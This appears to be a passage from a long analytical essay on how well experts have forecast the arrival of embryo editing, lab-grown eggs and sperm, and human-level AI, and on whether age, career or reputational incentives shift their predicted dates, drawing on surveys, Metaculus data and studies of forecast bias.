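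In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the first births from edited embryos, twin girls whose genes he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. His announcement came at the end of the "one to two decades" forecast in 1998, but his method differed from the one speakers described at UCLA. John Campbell, the other organiser, had proposed injecting an extra, artificial chromosome carrying sets of useful genes into the fertilised egg. He Jiankui instead used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places, which researchers developed only in 2012. The speakers' rough date therefore looks better than their understanding of how it would be done, and without CRISPR the first births might have come much later.

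The 2018 births also show that a technology can arrive in three senses, at very different times. It arrives technically when someone first uses it, clinically when tests have shown it to be safe and useful enough for doctors to offer, and legally when a country permits its use.

Embryo editing reached technical arrival in 2018, though even that is debatable. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV, and the girls' cells may not all carry the same change. Embryo editing had not reached clinical arrival by October 2026, and no regulator appears to have approved it. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019. If two scientists in 1998 had held exactly the same view of the science, one could have predicted "an edited baby within twenty years or so" and the other "approved embryo editing within twenty years or so", and only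 the first would have been right.

### The Hinxton Group's forecast for 2013 to 2023

The most specific old forecast concerns IVG, the making of eggs or sperm in the laboratory. In the Hinxton Group's *Consensus Statement* (2008), 43 people, including stem-cell biologists, fertility doctors, philosophers, lawyers and journal editors, anticipated that scientists would derive human eggs and sperm from stem cells in the laboratory, "in whole or at least in part", within 5 to 15 years (between April 2013 and April 2023). They warned that the pace of progress was hard to predict.

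The words "at least in part" leave room for several readings, and the forecast's score depends on which one is right.

| What would count as success | Outcome by April 2023 |
|---|---|
| One step from stem cell towards egg or sperm happens in a dish | already achieved in 2008 |
| Cells resembling immature sperm form in a dish | reported in 2012 |
| Eggs or sperm able to fertilise, with part of their development outside the dish | not achieved |
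| Eggs or sperm able to fertilise, made entirely in a dish | not achieved |

The fairest reading of the forecast is that scientists would make eggs or sperm that work, perhaps with some of the growth taking place in living tissue. The easier readings, under which the forecast could be called a success, are hard to defend given what the group wrote. Its members listed the early steps as already done, so they can't have been predicting those. They also wrote that a test of whether eggs or sperm are functional must include fertilisation and early embryonic development.

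On that reading, the forecast failed. Chapman (2023), in *Do Pluripotent Stem Cells Offer a New Path to Reproduction?*, wrote ten weeks before the deadline that nobody had yet turned pluripotent stem cells into human eggs or sperm. The July 2026 experiment with human cells in mice used the sort of mixed method that "in part" would allow, and it still fell short. According to Understanding Animal Research's *Lab-grown sperm nurtured on a mouse kidney*, the researcher Kotaro Sasaki hopes to try the next experiments in macaques because they would be unethical in humans. The predicted advance is now more than three years late, and nobody knows when it will come.

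Signs of delay appeared before the deadline. In 2009 Debra Mathews, a bioethicist who had helped lead the group, said its members expected human eggs and sperm to take at least another decade. That moved their earliest date from 2013 to 2019 in little more than a year, though it still left time to meet the deadline. In January 2018, about ten years into the 15, Fortune (2018) reported that a team at Cambridge's Gurdon Institute had reached the "halfway point" in understanding how the body makes sperm. This was discouraging, although the second half might have taken less time than the first.

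The group was right about the direction of the science. In 2008 scientists had achieved only some of the steps in other species, and within the 15 years they completed the whole process in mice. But the members seem to have underestimated how long it would take to repeat that success with human cells.

In 2008 Progress Educational Trust told its readers that the group expected these eggs and sperm to become "clinically practicable" within 5 to 15 years, which was a bolder forecast than the group had made. The group's dates were for making the cells in a laboratory. It gave no date for using them in reproduction, but it set conditions: oversight had to be in place first, early attempts should take place only as research, and doctors should follow the children's health over the long term. Anyone who scored the news report instead of the original forecast would find a much larger error and blame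 the scientists for it.

### Katsuhiko Hayashi's estimates

Hayashi's estimate of about seven years for viable human sperm is one of several he has given. In March 2023 he announced mice with two fathers. Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries* explains that his team induced male stem cells to lose their Y chromosome and duplicate their X chromosome, which made them female, and then grew eggs from them. The Hinxton Group had expected making eggs from male cells to be very difficult.

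Medical Brief's *Lab-grown mice created from two male cells* reports that Hayashi thought it would be technically possible to make a viable human egg from a man's skin cell within ten years, though some others considered this unlikely. Scientific American's *Mice with Two Fathers?* described human applications of the same result as "far in the future". The two statements are compatible because Hayashi was talking about a laboratory egg and the magazine about people having children. Hayashi also cautioned at a summit that there were "big differences between mice and humans", DW reports.

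He gave two more estimates in 2025. Femtech World reports that he announced the seven-year figure for sperm at a fertility conference in Paris that summer. In October, BioEdge's *Japanese scientists foresee artificial eggs and sperm in next decade* (2025) reported a radio interview in which he said he expected "artificial embryos" within five to ten years.

In calendar years, Hayashi's three estimates are an egg by 2033, sperm in about 2032, and embryos between 2030 and 2035. The dates agree well, and the wait he predicted got shorter as time passed. If his horizon had kept moving, he would have said "ten years" again in 2025. But each estimate was for a different product, so their agreement is weaker evidence of his consistency than agreement among three answers to the same question would be.

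Over a longer period the field looks less steady. The middle of the Hinxton Group's range was ten years away in 2008, as was Hayashi's limit for a human egg in 2023, so fifteen years of work had apparently brought the goal no closer. Part of the reason may be that Hayashi's goal, an egg made from a man's cell, is harder than the Hinxton Group's, which was eggs and sperm in general. Still, if Hayashi says "seven years" again in 2030, there will be a strong case that the predicted date keeps receding.

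None of these three estimates is a date for treatment. Mitinori Saitou of Kyoto University, another leader in the field, told the same radio reporter that it would take many years of experiments to make sure embryos from laboratory eggs and sperm do not carry dangerous mutations. That fits his team's estimate of more than ten years until a birth.

Legal changes may take even longer. In Britain, treatment with such cells was illegal when the Hinxton Group published its statement in 2008. In 2025, the country's fertility regulator was still urging the government to address the subject explicitly.

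All this makes one popular forecast look early. Chapman recounts that Henry Greely, a law professor, speculated in a 2016 book that within twenty to forty years most people in developed countries would have children from eggs or sperm made from stem cells. The near end of his range is 2036, only about four years after Hayashi expects the first viable human sperm. In those four years, the safety research and legal changes would have to happen, and most prospective parents would have to decide against conceiving in the usual way. The far end, 2056, is at least possible.

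### A few dozen forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into a single distribution. It is the closest thing to a repeated survey on this subject, but anyone can enter a forecast, with or without expertise in biology.

In November 2025, the 71 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the first human baby from stem cell-derived gametes be born?* (2019) gave a median date of January 2034, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and June 2039. By June 2026, with 72 forecasters, the median had moved one month earlier, to December 2033.

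A user of the site, emilowk (2021), posed almost the same question about human IVG in *When will we see the first live birth*. The median among 46 forecasters was March 2032, 21 months earlier than for stem-cell-derived gametes. The IVG date can consistently be earlier, because any baby from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm is also an IVG baby, while IVG could in principle start from other cells. But the leading teams all work with stem cells, so this difference is small in practice. The gap more likely arose because different people answered the two questions, and in groups this small a few people can move the median.

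These medians are also hard to reconcile with the scientists' expectations. A baby born in March 2032 would have to be conceived by the middle of 2031, a year before Hayashi expects to have viable sperm. Even the later median, December 2033, leaves only about eight months between Hayashi's expected date and conception, far less than the many years of safety work that Saitou describes.

The combined forecasts don't show the forecasters' reasons. They may think that another laboratory will succeed sooner, perhaps with eggs. They may also expect somebody to go ahead without the safety work, as He Jiankui did, since the two questions are only about a first birth. Or they may not have compared their dates with the scientists'.

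### Many variants at once

Dates for large polygenic change are even scarcer. The geneticist Peter Visscher and his colleagues wrote in *Nature* in January 2025 that editing many DNA variants in embryos could become feasible within about three decades. This date is an informed opinion that they used as a starting point for modelling how such editing would affect people's risk of disease. They did not derive it from a survey or a list of missing steps.

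For embryo selection, as opposed to editing, 38 people had forecast on Metaculus by June 2026 when the first baby would be born from an embryo chosen by its polygenic scores from at least 50 eggs collected at once. The median then was October 2034, and the middle half of the probability ran from September 2028 to May 2043. Clinics already offer polygenic scores for ordinary IVF embryos, so the difficult part of this milestone is getting enough eggs, which IVG could supply. Even the best of 50 embryos can carry only variants that its parents already had, so the date is not a forecast of large-scale genetic change.

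Another question on the site is whether embryo editing or IVG will have more success by 2035 in clinical trials of human trait selection. Forecasters put 45.9% on editing, 32.3% on IVG and the rest on neither. Only four people had answered, so the figures are not precise to a decimal place.

Several American startups, including Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced in 2025 that they wanted to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. That May, three professional bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on editing embryos that would become children. If governments adopted and enforced it, the first lawful treatment could not come before 2035, however fast the science moved. Otherwise, a company could look for a country with weak rules. Forecasting the date of the first lawful treatment therefore mostly means predicting politics, which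 geneticists have no special advantage in doing.

### Scoring the forecasts

Listed together, the forecasts look like this in October 2026.

| Made in | Source | Milestone | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Gordon and Helmer | control over some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 50% chance by 2000 | about right for patients' own cells, 18 years early for embryos |
| 1964 | Gordon and Helmer | a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 50% chance by 1990 | about 30 years early |
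| 1998 | Fox | readiness for a first germline trial | not before 2008–2018 | correct, but hard to get wrong |
| 1998 | Center for Genetics and Society, quoting Hood | germline work replaces treatment of body tissues | 2048 | open |
| 2008 | *Consensus Statement* | human eggs and sperm from stem cells, at least partly in the laboratory | 2013–2023 | at least 3 years early |
| 2016 | Chapman, on Greely | most people in developed countries reproduce this way | 2036–2056 | open |
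| 2023 | Medical Brief, on Hayashi | viable human egg from a man's skin cell | by 2033 | open |
| 2025 | Femtech World, on Hayashi | viable human sperm | about 2032 | open |
| 2025 | BioEdge, on Hayashi | artificial human embryos | 2030–2035 | open |
| 2026 | emilowk's page on Metaculus | first baby from stem-cell-derived eggs or sperm | December 2033 | open |

Only four of these ten forecasts can be scored. Two predicted too early a date, one was either accurate or too early depending on what the panel meant, and one gave only an earliest date. The technology did not clearly arrive sooner than the experts expected in any of the four cases. This is consistent with experts tending to be over-optimistic, but four forecasts is a very small sample, and two of them came from the same study.

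The Hinxton Group's miss is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its members gave no probability for their range. The miss counts against them much more if they were nearly certain of those dates than if they were only 80% sure.

The next useful test will come in 2032 and 2033, Hayashi's predicted dates for sperm and eggs. Judging his forecast will require care, because by then newspapers may well misreport it as a promise of babies.

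## Do experts place breakthroughs within their own lives or careers?

Forecasters who hope to see a technology in their lifetimes, or to help build it, have a personal reason to want it by a certain year. The lifetime-horizon hypothesis is that people predict that hoped-for breakthroughs will arrive just before their own deaths. The career-horizon hypothesis is that experts base their dates on how many working years they have left. Nearly all the evidence concerns AI, and the data behind the original claim no longer exist.

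### A talk in Linz and the law named after it

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk in Linz, Austria, called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for people who had publicly predicted that humans would copy their minds into computers, and compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, later wrote in a book that "the years matched up for each of them", in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints.

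Nobody can check this, because Maes did not write up her talk or keep the data, according to *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). The Ars Electronica festival catalogue lists a piece by her, but under the title "Building Artificial Creatures". So we don't know how many forecasters she found, how she searched for them, or how close to age seventy a predicted date had to fall to count as a match. A perfect match among forty strangers would be far more surprising than one among four colleagues.

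Kelly turned the observation into a law, which he named after Maes and Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope and thought it applied to other technologies too. The law holds that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. This is looser than Maes's finding, in which the predicted dates fell close to a particular birthday. A thirty-year-old who expects mind-copying next year, for example, fits Kelly's law but contradicts Maes's finding.

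With a researcher's help, Kelly also collected every prediction he could find of the Singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human intelligence and the future becomes impossible to imagine. About half the forecasters expected it before their deaths, if they lived to be 100. That is a generous assumption, since it gives a forty-year-old sixty years for the prediction to come true, and assuming a life of 80 years could only lower the share. Half falls short of the "most" in his law, so the count doesn't support it, though it does show that many people expect the Singularity in their lifetimes.

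He suggested that the pattern arises because people find it hard to picture the world after their own deaths, so they place their forecasts in the period they can imagine. This explanation doesn't depend on fear of death, so if he is right, the effect should also appear for technologies that would not prolong the forecaster's life.

### Two career motives that pull in opposite directions

The best-known version of the claim about careers is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Carrigan's *Two decades as the sweet spot for prognosticators of radical change* quotes it in full. Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot" for people who predict radical change, because it is soon enough to attract attention but far enough away for a series of breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe in detail. He adds that a typical forecaster's career may have about twenty years left, which limits the damage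 to their reputation if a bold prediction fails.

Only the last of these reasons depends on the forecaster's age. A twenty-year forecast gets the same attention and leaves the same time for breakthroughs whether a doctoral student or a professor near retirement makes it. Bostrom's remark therefore combines a claim about careers with a claim about a habit that people of any age could share.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, describe a reputational motive for predicting that AI is fifteen to twenty-five years away. The expert gets credit for working on something relevant, and nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the expert's current career. A reader commenting on Armstrong's earlier blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, suggested that forecasters need only wait until people forget, which may happen before retirement.

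But an expert may also want the technology to arrive before they retire. Someone who has spent decades on human-level AI would presumably like to help build it. That hope favours a date before retirement, while an expert who fears being held to account has reason to choose a date at or after it. A researcher could feel both, in which case the two motives might cancel out.

Imprecise evidence about where predicted dates fall in experts' careers is hard to interpret. If a study found that the dates tended to fall "around retirement", we would need to know whether they fell before or after it to tell whether the experts were hopeful or cautious.

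### What each claim predicts about age

The table shows three hypothetical forecasters, aged 35, 50 and 62 in 2026, who will each retire at 67 and die at 80. The last column shows the date each would give if they all habitually predicted that the technology was twenty years away.

| Age in 2026 | Retires in | Dies in | Date under a shared twenty-year habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 2058 | 2071 | 2046 |
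| 50 | 2043 | 2056 | 2046 |
| 62 | 2031 | 2044 | 2046 |

If experts choose dates because they hope to take part in the breakthrough, the 35-year-old should name a year shortly before 2058 and the 62-year-old a year shortly before 2031. If they choose dates because they fear being held to account, they should name those years or slightly later ones. Under the lifetime-horizon hypothesis, they should name years shortly before 2071 and 2044 respectively.

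With any of these personal horizons, older people expect a shorter wait. In the strict versions, each extra year of age shortens the wait by one year, as with the retirement dates in the table, which are 32, 17 and 5 years away. If experts instead share a habit of forecasting 20 years ahead, age should make no difference.

A survey that finds no link between experts' ages and how far away they place a breakthrough counts against the idea that they place it within their own lives or careers. It doesn't refute the idea that experts habitually predict breakthroughs in about twenty years, because that habit would also produce no link with age. Experts could choose twenty years because it sounds exciting and can't be checked soon, regardless of when they expect to retire.

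The table also shows a weakness in Bostrom's career argument. A twenty-year forecast reaches its target date at retirement only for someone who is 47. The 62-year-old would be 82 by 2046, long past any professional embarrassment. The 35-year-old would be 55, with twelve more years of work in which colleagues could bring up a missed forecast. If people chose their dates to protect their reputations, we would expect the youngest to avoid twenty-year forecasts.

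### How many public forecasts fall near the forecaster's death?

The main data for testing these claims are public statements about AI going back to 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of the 257 predictions they collected, 95 implied a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year.

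Kaj Sotala then compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' lifespans, assuming that everyone would live to 80. According to *AI timeline predictions*, 31 of the 65 usable predictions had AI arriving before the forecaster's expected death, and 34 had it arriving after. Some people had made several predictions, so he also counted only the earliest from each person. Of those 46 predictions, 19 fell before the expected death and 27 after.

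Fewer than half the dates fell within a lifetime, which contradicts Kelly's law. But Sotala's selection favoured this result. He included a prediction only if the forecaster's age was on record or the date was so distant that the forecaster would obviously be dead. This excluded near dates from forecasters of unknown age, so the true share within a lifetime may be higher.

The data also offer little support for Maes's version of the claim, that predicted dates fall close to the predictor's own death. In the blog post, 6 of 37 predictions (16%) fell within five years before or after the predictor's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala later found 12 of 55 (22%).

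Sotala listed all 37 gaps between the forecast date and the forecaster's expected death. They range from 41 years before death to 184 years after it, and most are decades long. The median is two years after death only because dates far too early for the law balance those far too late, so someone who saw only the median might wrongly think Sotala had confirmed the law.

Some predicted dates will fall near the forecaster's expected death by chance. Suppose everyone puts AI exactly twenty years away, and forecasters' ages are spread evenly between 30 and 80. Those aged 55 to 65, a fifth of the group, will then name a date within five years of their eightieth birthday. So 20% of dates would fall near death even if no forecaster considered their own lifespan. The observed shares of 16% and 22% are close to this.

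The same calculation shows why counting dates "within a lifetime" is a weak test. In this imaginary group, the 60% of forecasters who are under 60 expect AI before they turn 80. If we assume everyone lives to 100, as Kelly did, all the forecasters expect AI within their lifetimes. A habit of predicting AI twenty years ahead would therefore fully confirm Kelly's law without any wishful thinking about death.

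The ages in this example are invented, and real ones would allow a better test. One reader of Armstrong's post asked what proportion of the predictions would fall within the forecaster's lifetime if predictions and ages were paired at random. If the true pairings put many more predicted dates just before death than the random pairings, that would be good evidence for the lifetime-horizon hypothesis. The only reply was that the data looked roughly like what chance would produce.

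### The cluster at fifteen to twenty-five years

Armstrong and Sotala did find support for a shared habit of placing the date about 20 years ahead. Of the 95 predicted dates, 34 (36%) were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 followed much the same pattern as the rest.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that predictions made before and after 2000 placed AI a similar number of years away. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it allowed was only 0.13. The predicted date therefore seems to move back as time passes. AI can't have been about twenty years away in both the 1960s and the 2000s, so if forecasters in both periods said it was, many of them must have been wrong.

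That is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the statements came from a period of ten or twenty years, which gave the horizon little time to move. All six statements from before 1980 predicted arrival in less than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only one time in 64. So the earliest forecasters seem to have had a shorter horizon, although a larger early survey was not unusually optimistic.

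Armstrong's method may also have created part of the cluster. When someone gave a range, he used its midpoint. A prediction that AI would arrive "within forty years" could mean anything up to forty, but if he read it as a range, he would have recorded it as twenty. He had to make such judgements because very few people had given a date by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving.

The comparison with failed predictions is also biased. A prediction made in 1975 could fail by 2012 only if the date it gave was less than 37 years away, so a set of failed predictions will always overrepresent short distances. Armstrong also noted that many early sceptics said AI was impossible. They gave no date, so they are missing from the data on distances, which makes opinion in the early decades look more uniform than it was.

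Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, with 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions falling 16–25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. They took the label "expert authority" to mean that the person was an expert. Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

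Sotala's comparison of predicted dates with forecasters' deaths doesn't depend on that column, and neither does the overall cluster. But the corrected labels make the habit look less universal. When Armstrong regrouped the statements by the forecasters' occupations, 54% of predictions by people working specifically on artificial general intelligence put AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% by futurists, 27% by other AI researchers and 13% by everyone else. He called the data "incredibly sparse", and some groups contain only a handful of people, so the exact percentages mean little.

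The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022 don't show the cluster at about twenty years, since their dates were around forty years away. If researchers did tend to predict AI within twenty years at that time, the tendency appeared in some researchers' public statements but not in the group's survey answers. People who expect AI soon have more reason to speak publicly about it, so the cluster could reflect who makes predictions in public as well as how people choose a date.

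### The correlation with age

AI Impacts tested the link with age directly. It removed duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions that one person had made within ten years from the collection, and added some missing predictions. The cleaned version happens to have 65 entries too, but they aren't the same 65 that Sotala used. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between age and distance is −0.017, which means there is almost no linear relationship. Age accounts for about 0.03% of the variation in distance.

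With 65 people, though, the estimate is not very precise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.23, and it would be wider if some ages were missing.

The lifetime-horizon hypothesis doesn't predict a correlation anywhere near −1 either, because many other things affect people's dates. If each year of age takes one year off the distance, on average, the expected correlation is

−(standard deviation of ages) ÷ (standard deviation of distances)

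Suppose the standard deviation is 12 years for ages and 45 years for forecast distances, which is plausible for a collection that includes dates a century or more away. The expected correlation is then −12/45, or about −0.27. This is only just outside the confidence interval, so even the strict version of the hypothesis is hard to rule out, and a weaker version could easily be true. A few people who predict that AI will arrive in the distant future add so much variation that they could hide a real effect among everyone else.

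AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* concludes that the law probably doesn't hold for human-level AI, but says it might hold for mind-copying. People who hope to escape death should care most about technologies that could save them, and human-level AI would do this less directly than mind-copying, so Maes may have been right about the people she studied. The distinction is reasonable, but it leaves no surviving evidence for or against the original claim.

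AI Impacts proposed another way to look for wishful thinking. If hope leads people to forecast earlier dates, those who expect AI to be good for society should also expect it sooner. Zhang and colleagues included a measure of this optimism in their analysis of the 2019 survey and found almost no relationship with respondents' forecasts. The coefficient was −0.028, which is in the direction expected from wishful thinking but far too small to be statistically significant.

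### Age and seniority in the surveys

Surveys offer larger samples than the collection of public statements, and the respondents didn't choose to publicise their dates. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) analysed the 2016 survey and measured seniority as the number of years since a researcher began a PhD. Zhang and colleagues used the number of years since the first degree as a stand-in for age. Both teams fitted statistical models to the logarithm of the number of years until each person's 50% date, so a coefficient translates into a percentage change in that number.

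| Survey | Measure | Coefficient | Standard error | Change in distance for more senior people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, Grace and colleagues | years since starting a PhD | +0.097 | 0.131 | 10% longer |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues, personal background only | years since first degree | −0.089 | 0.077 | 9% shorter |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues, all variables | years since first degree | −0.070 | 0.087 | 7% shorter |

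None of these results is statistically significant, and the two surveys found effects in opposite directions. The 2016 team standardised its measures, so its coefficient normally describes the effect of one standard deviation of seniority. The size of the standard errors suggests that the 2019 figures are on a similar scale.

To see what this rules out, we can compare researchers aged 30 and 38, assuming that one standard deviation is eight years. They have 37 and 29 years left until retirement at 67. If forecast distance is proportional to the working years left, the older researcher's should be 22% shorter, giving a coefficient of −0.24. If it is proportional to the years left in an 80-year life, which are 50 and 42, the coefficient should be −0.17.

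The average of the 2016 result and the estimate from the fuller 2019 model, weighted by precision, is a coefficient of about −0.02 with a standard error of 0.07. That makes the strict career hypothesis very unlikely and the strict lifetime hypothesis somewhat unlikely, but an effect half as strong as either would be too small to detect. If the real standard deviation of seniority was only four years, even the strict career hypothesis would be compatible with the data.

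The surveys can detect large differences between groups. In 2016, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. That gap is far larger than any effect of seniority in the same data.

The surveys are a limited test because respondents tended to be early in their careers. Their median career length in 2016 was six years, and they had been in the field for an average of 8.6 years, compared with 11.1 for researchers who didn't respond. If experts place breakthroughs within their own careers, the effect should be clearest among people close to retirement. A 62-year-old, for example, should predict a date only about five years away. The surveys probably reached few such people.

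The 2016 survey was also confidential, so experts who shade their public forecasts to protect their reputations had no reason to shade their answers. The surveys are therefore a fair test of whether hope influences private beliefs, but a poor test of Bostrom's reputational argument. That argument has to be tested on the public statements, which are a small sample with messier dates.

### Older people or an older generation?

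A survey from a single year cannot separate the effect of a person's age from the effect of when they were born. An AI researcher who was 62 in 2016 had worked through the collapse of funding and confidence in the field in the 1980s and 1990s. That experience may have led older researchers to predict later dates. If nearing retirement also pushed them toward earlier dates, the two effects could cancel out and leave no visible link between age and forecast.

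A similar problem could create a false effect among public forecasters. Kelly pointed out that most baby boomers, born around 1950, would be dead by 2040, which was also the average predicted date for the Singularity. If most forecasters belong to one generation, they can expect to die at around the same time. A date they copied from one another would then look the same as a date each had chosen to fall within their own lifetime.

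Surveying the same people twice avoids some of this confusion, because a person's expected retirement date doesn't move as they get older. Someone who expects HLMI just before they retire in 2050 should still say 2050 when asked again three years later, while someone who always says HLMI is twenty years away should add three years to their date. The 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 fit neither pattern, because their combined forecast was 14 years later in the second survey, but the group is too small to settle the question.

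The later AI Impacts surveys are more informative. If the typical respondent was 30 in every round, the group's 2016 forecast put HLMI at about the time this person would turn 75, well after retirement, and the December 2024 forecast put it at about age 48, in the middle of a career. Researchers' expected retirements and deaths can't have moved 27 years closer between the two surveys, so they don't explain the change. Expected retirement or death could still have a small influence on each person's forecast, while news about AI shifts everyone's forecasts together.

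### Could anyone run the same test on germline researchers?

It isn't clear whether anyone has compared germline researchers' forecasts with their ages. The forecasts in the previous section are poorly suited to this comparison. The Hinxton Group's 43 members issued a single range, and RAND's 1964 panel reported a median and a middle range, so neither shows whether younger and older members gave different forecasts. Katsuhiko Hayashi's estimates come from one person, and measuring a correlation with age requires forecasts from many people.

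Personal motives may also differ. Embryo editing and laboratory-grown eggs would not save a researcher from death, so there is less reason to expect the pattern Maes described. A scientist could still hope to see the first birth before retiring. Kelly's idea that people can't imagine the world after their own deaths would apply as much to germline engineering as to AI.

The existing dates are weak evidence against the reputational motive. Hayashi expects viable human sperm in about seven years. Assuming retirement at 67, anyone under 60 who gives such a date will still be working when it arrives. The Hinxton Group's latest date was fifteen years away, so only members who were already at least 52 would have retired by then. People mainly concerned with avoiding embarrassment would have chosen later dates or, like the scientists at the 1998 symposium, given only an earliest date.

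A proper test would be cheap. Researchers could ask a hundred germline scientists for their year of birth, when they plan to retire, and when they expect the first birth from laboratory-grown eggs or sperm. If the scientists' ages and forecast dates each had a standard deviation of about ten years, the standard error on the effect of age would be

10 ÷ (10 × √100) = 0.1 years of distance per year of age

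If experts strictly placed breakthroughs within their own lives or careers, the effect would be −1, and even an effect of −0.3 would be detectable. The same survey of AI researchers would be about a third as precise if their dates had a standard deviation of 30 years. Asking the germline scientists again five years later would show whether each person's date had stayed the same or moved later as time passed.

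## Do rewards for early, striking or cautious predictions shift the dates?

An expert with no personal hopes for a technology can still gain by publishing a date she doesn't believe. Unusual views attract attention, cautious ones protect a reputation, and being proved right brings credit. Economists have mostly studied these rewards among people who forecast growth, interest rates and company profits, because such forecasts can be checked within months. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) examines the credit for being proved right soon, a reward that matters more for new technologies.

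### Right early, wrong late

Suppose a forecasting website asks whether a baby from laboratory-grown eggs will be born before 2050. If the birth comes in 2031, forecasters who gave it a high probability get credit that year. If it never comes, those who gave it a low probability have to wait until 2050 for their credit. An election result, by contrast, arrives on the same day whoever wins. Hoga and Lehmann's argument concerns unscheduled events like the birth, and its only assumption about forecasters is that they prefer a reward now to the same reward later.

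They start with a best-of-three match in which Alice has won the first game. She can win the match after game two or game three, but she can lose it only after game three. A website scores forecasts by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if she wins, 0 if she loses), a rule under which honesty normally pays best. If a forecaster values points awarded after game two more than points awarded after game three, her best report becomes

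(p + qr) ÷ (1 + qr)

where p is the true chance that Alice wins the match, q is the chance that she wins it in game two, and r is the extra value of the earlier points. With evenly matched players, p is 75% and q is 50%. A forecaster who values early points 10% more should then say about 76%.

For a whole distribution of dates, the best report is

G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−rT) | T ≤ t] ÷ E[e^(−rT)]

F(t) is the probability of arrival by time t that the forecaster believes, and G(t) is the probability she reports. T is the time of arrival, r is her yearly discount rate, and e^(−rT) is what a reward paid at time T is worth to her today. The fraction compares the average value of rewards for arrivals up to t with the average value for all arrivals. She receives rewards for early arrivals sooner, so the fraction is never below 1 and G(t) is never below F(t).

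If a forecaster thinks a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years and discounts the future at 3% a year, the formula becomes (1 − e^(−0.03t)) ÷ (1 − e^(−1.5)).

| Years from now | Probability she believes | Probability she reports |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 20% | 33% |
| 25 | 50% | 68% |
| 40 | 80% | 90% |

Her true median is 25 years away, but she reports a median of about 16. At a discount rate of 1% she would report 22 years, and at 10% about 7.

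The effect reverses when only failure can be confirmed early. If a forecaster is asked whether a company will survive until 2040, a prediction of survival could be proved wrong next year but can't be confirmed until 2040, so impatience makes her too pessimistic. The effect is also weaker for an expert who names one near date. Someone who says "by 2030" would be visibly wrong by 2031 if the technology hadn't arrived, so the embarrassment would also come soon.

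### The test on Metaculus

Nobody can observe what forecasters truly believe, so Hoga and Lehmann looked for the effect of impatience in how well calibrated forecasts were. Metaculus awards reputation points as soon as an outcome is known. If impatience distorts forecasts, the site's users should overestimate the probability of unscheduled events but not scheduled ones.

Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions by hand. They compared 775 questions about scheduled events, such as whether Republicans would control the US Senate after the 2022 election, with 798 about unscheduled events that could happen early, such as whether Ukraine would cut Russia's land route to Crimea before 2024. They kept only questions whose outcome had to be known by August 2024. Otherwise the data would have included recent events that happened surprisingly early and left out those still pending.

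When forecasters gave a 25% chance, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and unscheduled events 17.1% of the time. This gap could have arisen because different people answer different questions, so Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's record on scheduled events with their record on unscheduled ones. They used 202 people who, for each type, had made at least 80 forecasts covering at least 40 events.

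The topics also differed. Elections made up a quarter of the forecasts about scheduled events but only 3% of those about unscheduled events, and technology was three times as common among the unscheduled ones. To correct for this, Hoga and Lehmann gave more weight to forecasts on topics that were rare for their type of event, but this hardly changed the result.

The fitted model implies that forecasters gave scheduled events that happen 70% of the time an average probability of about 70%. They gave unscheduled events with the same frequency about 79%. The gap was smaller for less likely events. At a true frequency of 30%, the averages were 33% for scheduled events and 36% for unscheduled ones.

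### How much of the gap is impatience?

The study is observational, because nobody assigned events at random to be scheduled or unscheduled. The forecasts also had short horizons, with a median of 118 days and a mean of 227. Hoga and Lehmann expect impatience to harm long-range forecasts more, because its effect has longer to build up, but they warn against assuming that the effect would be the same size in other settings.

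The short horizon is a problem for their explanation. In their model, a forecaster moves from 70% to 79% only if she values points received when the event happens about 1.6 times as much as points received at the deadline. Suppose the events happen two months before the deadline on average, which is half the median horizon. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a two-month wait would raise her forecast by about a tenth of a percentage point. To raise it by nine percentage points, she would have to value a point today about as much as 19 points a year from now. That is extreme, even though people can be very impatient about small rewards.

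A cognitive bias could also explain these results, because people may overestimate how often things change, and unscheduled events are mostly changes. Hoga and Lehmann accept that they can't fully separate such a bias from impatience, but they think impatience is more likely because of a small set of questions that asked whether something would *not* happen. Forecasters' probabilities on those questions were too low, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence against a habit of giving high numbers, but poor evidence against a tendency to overestimate change, because someone who overestimates the chance of a coup will also underestimate the chance of no coup.

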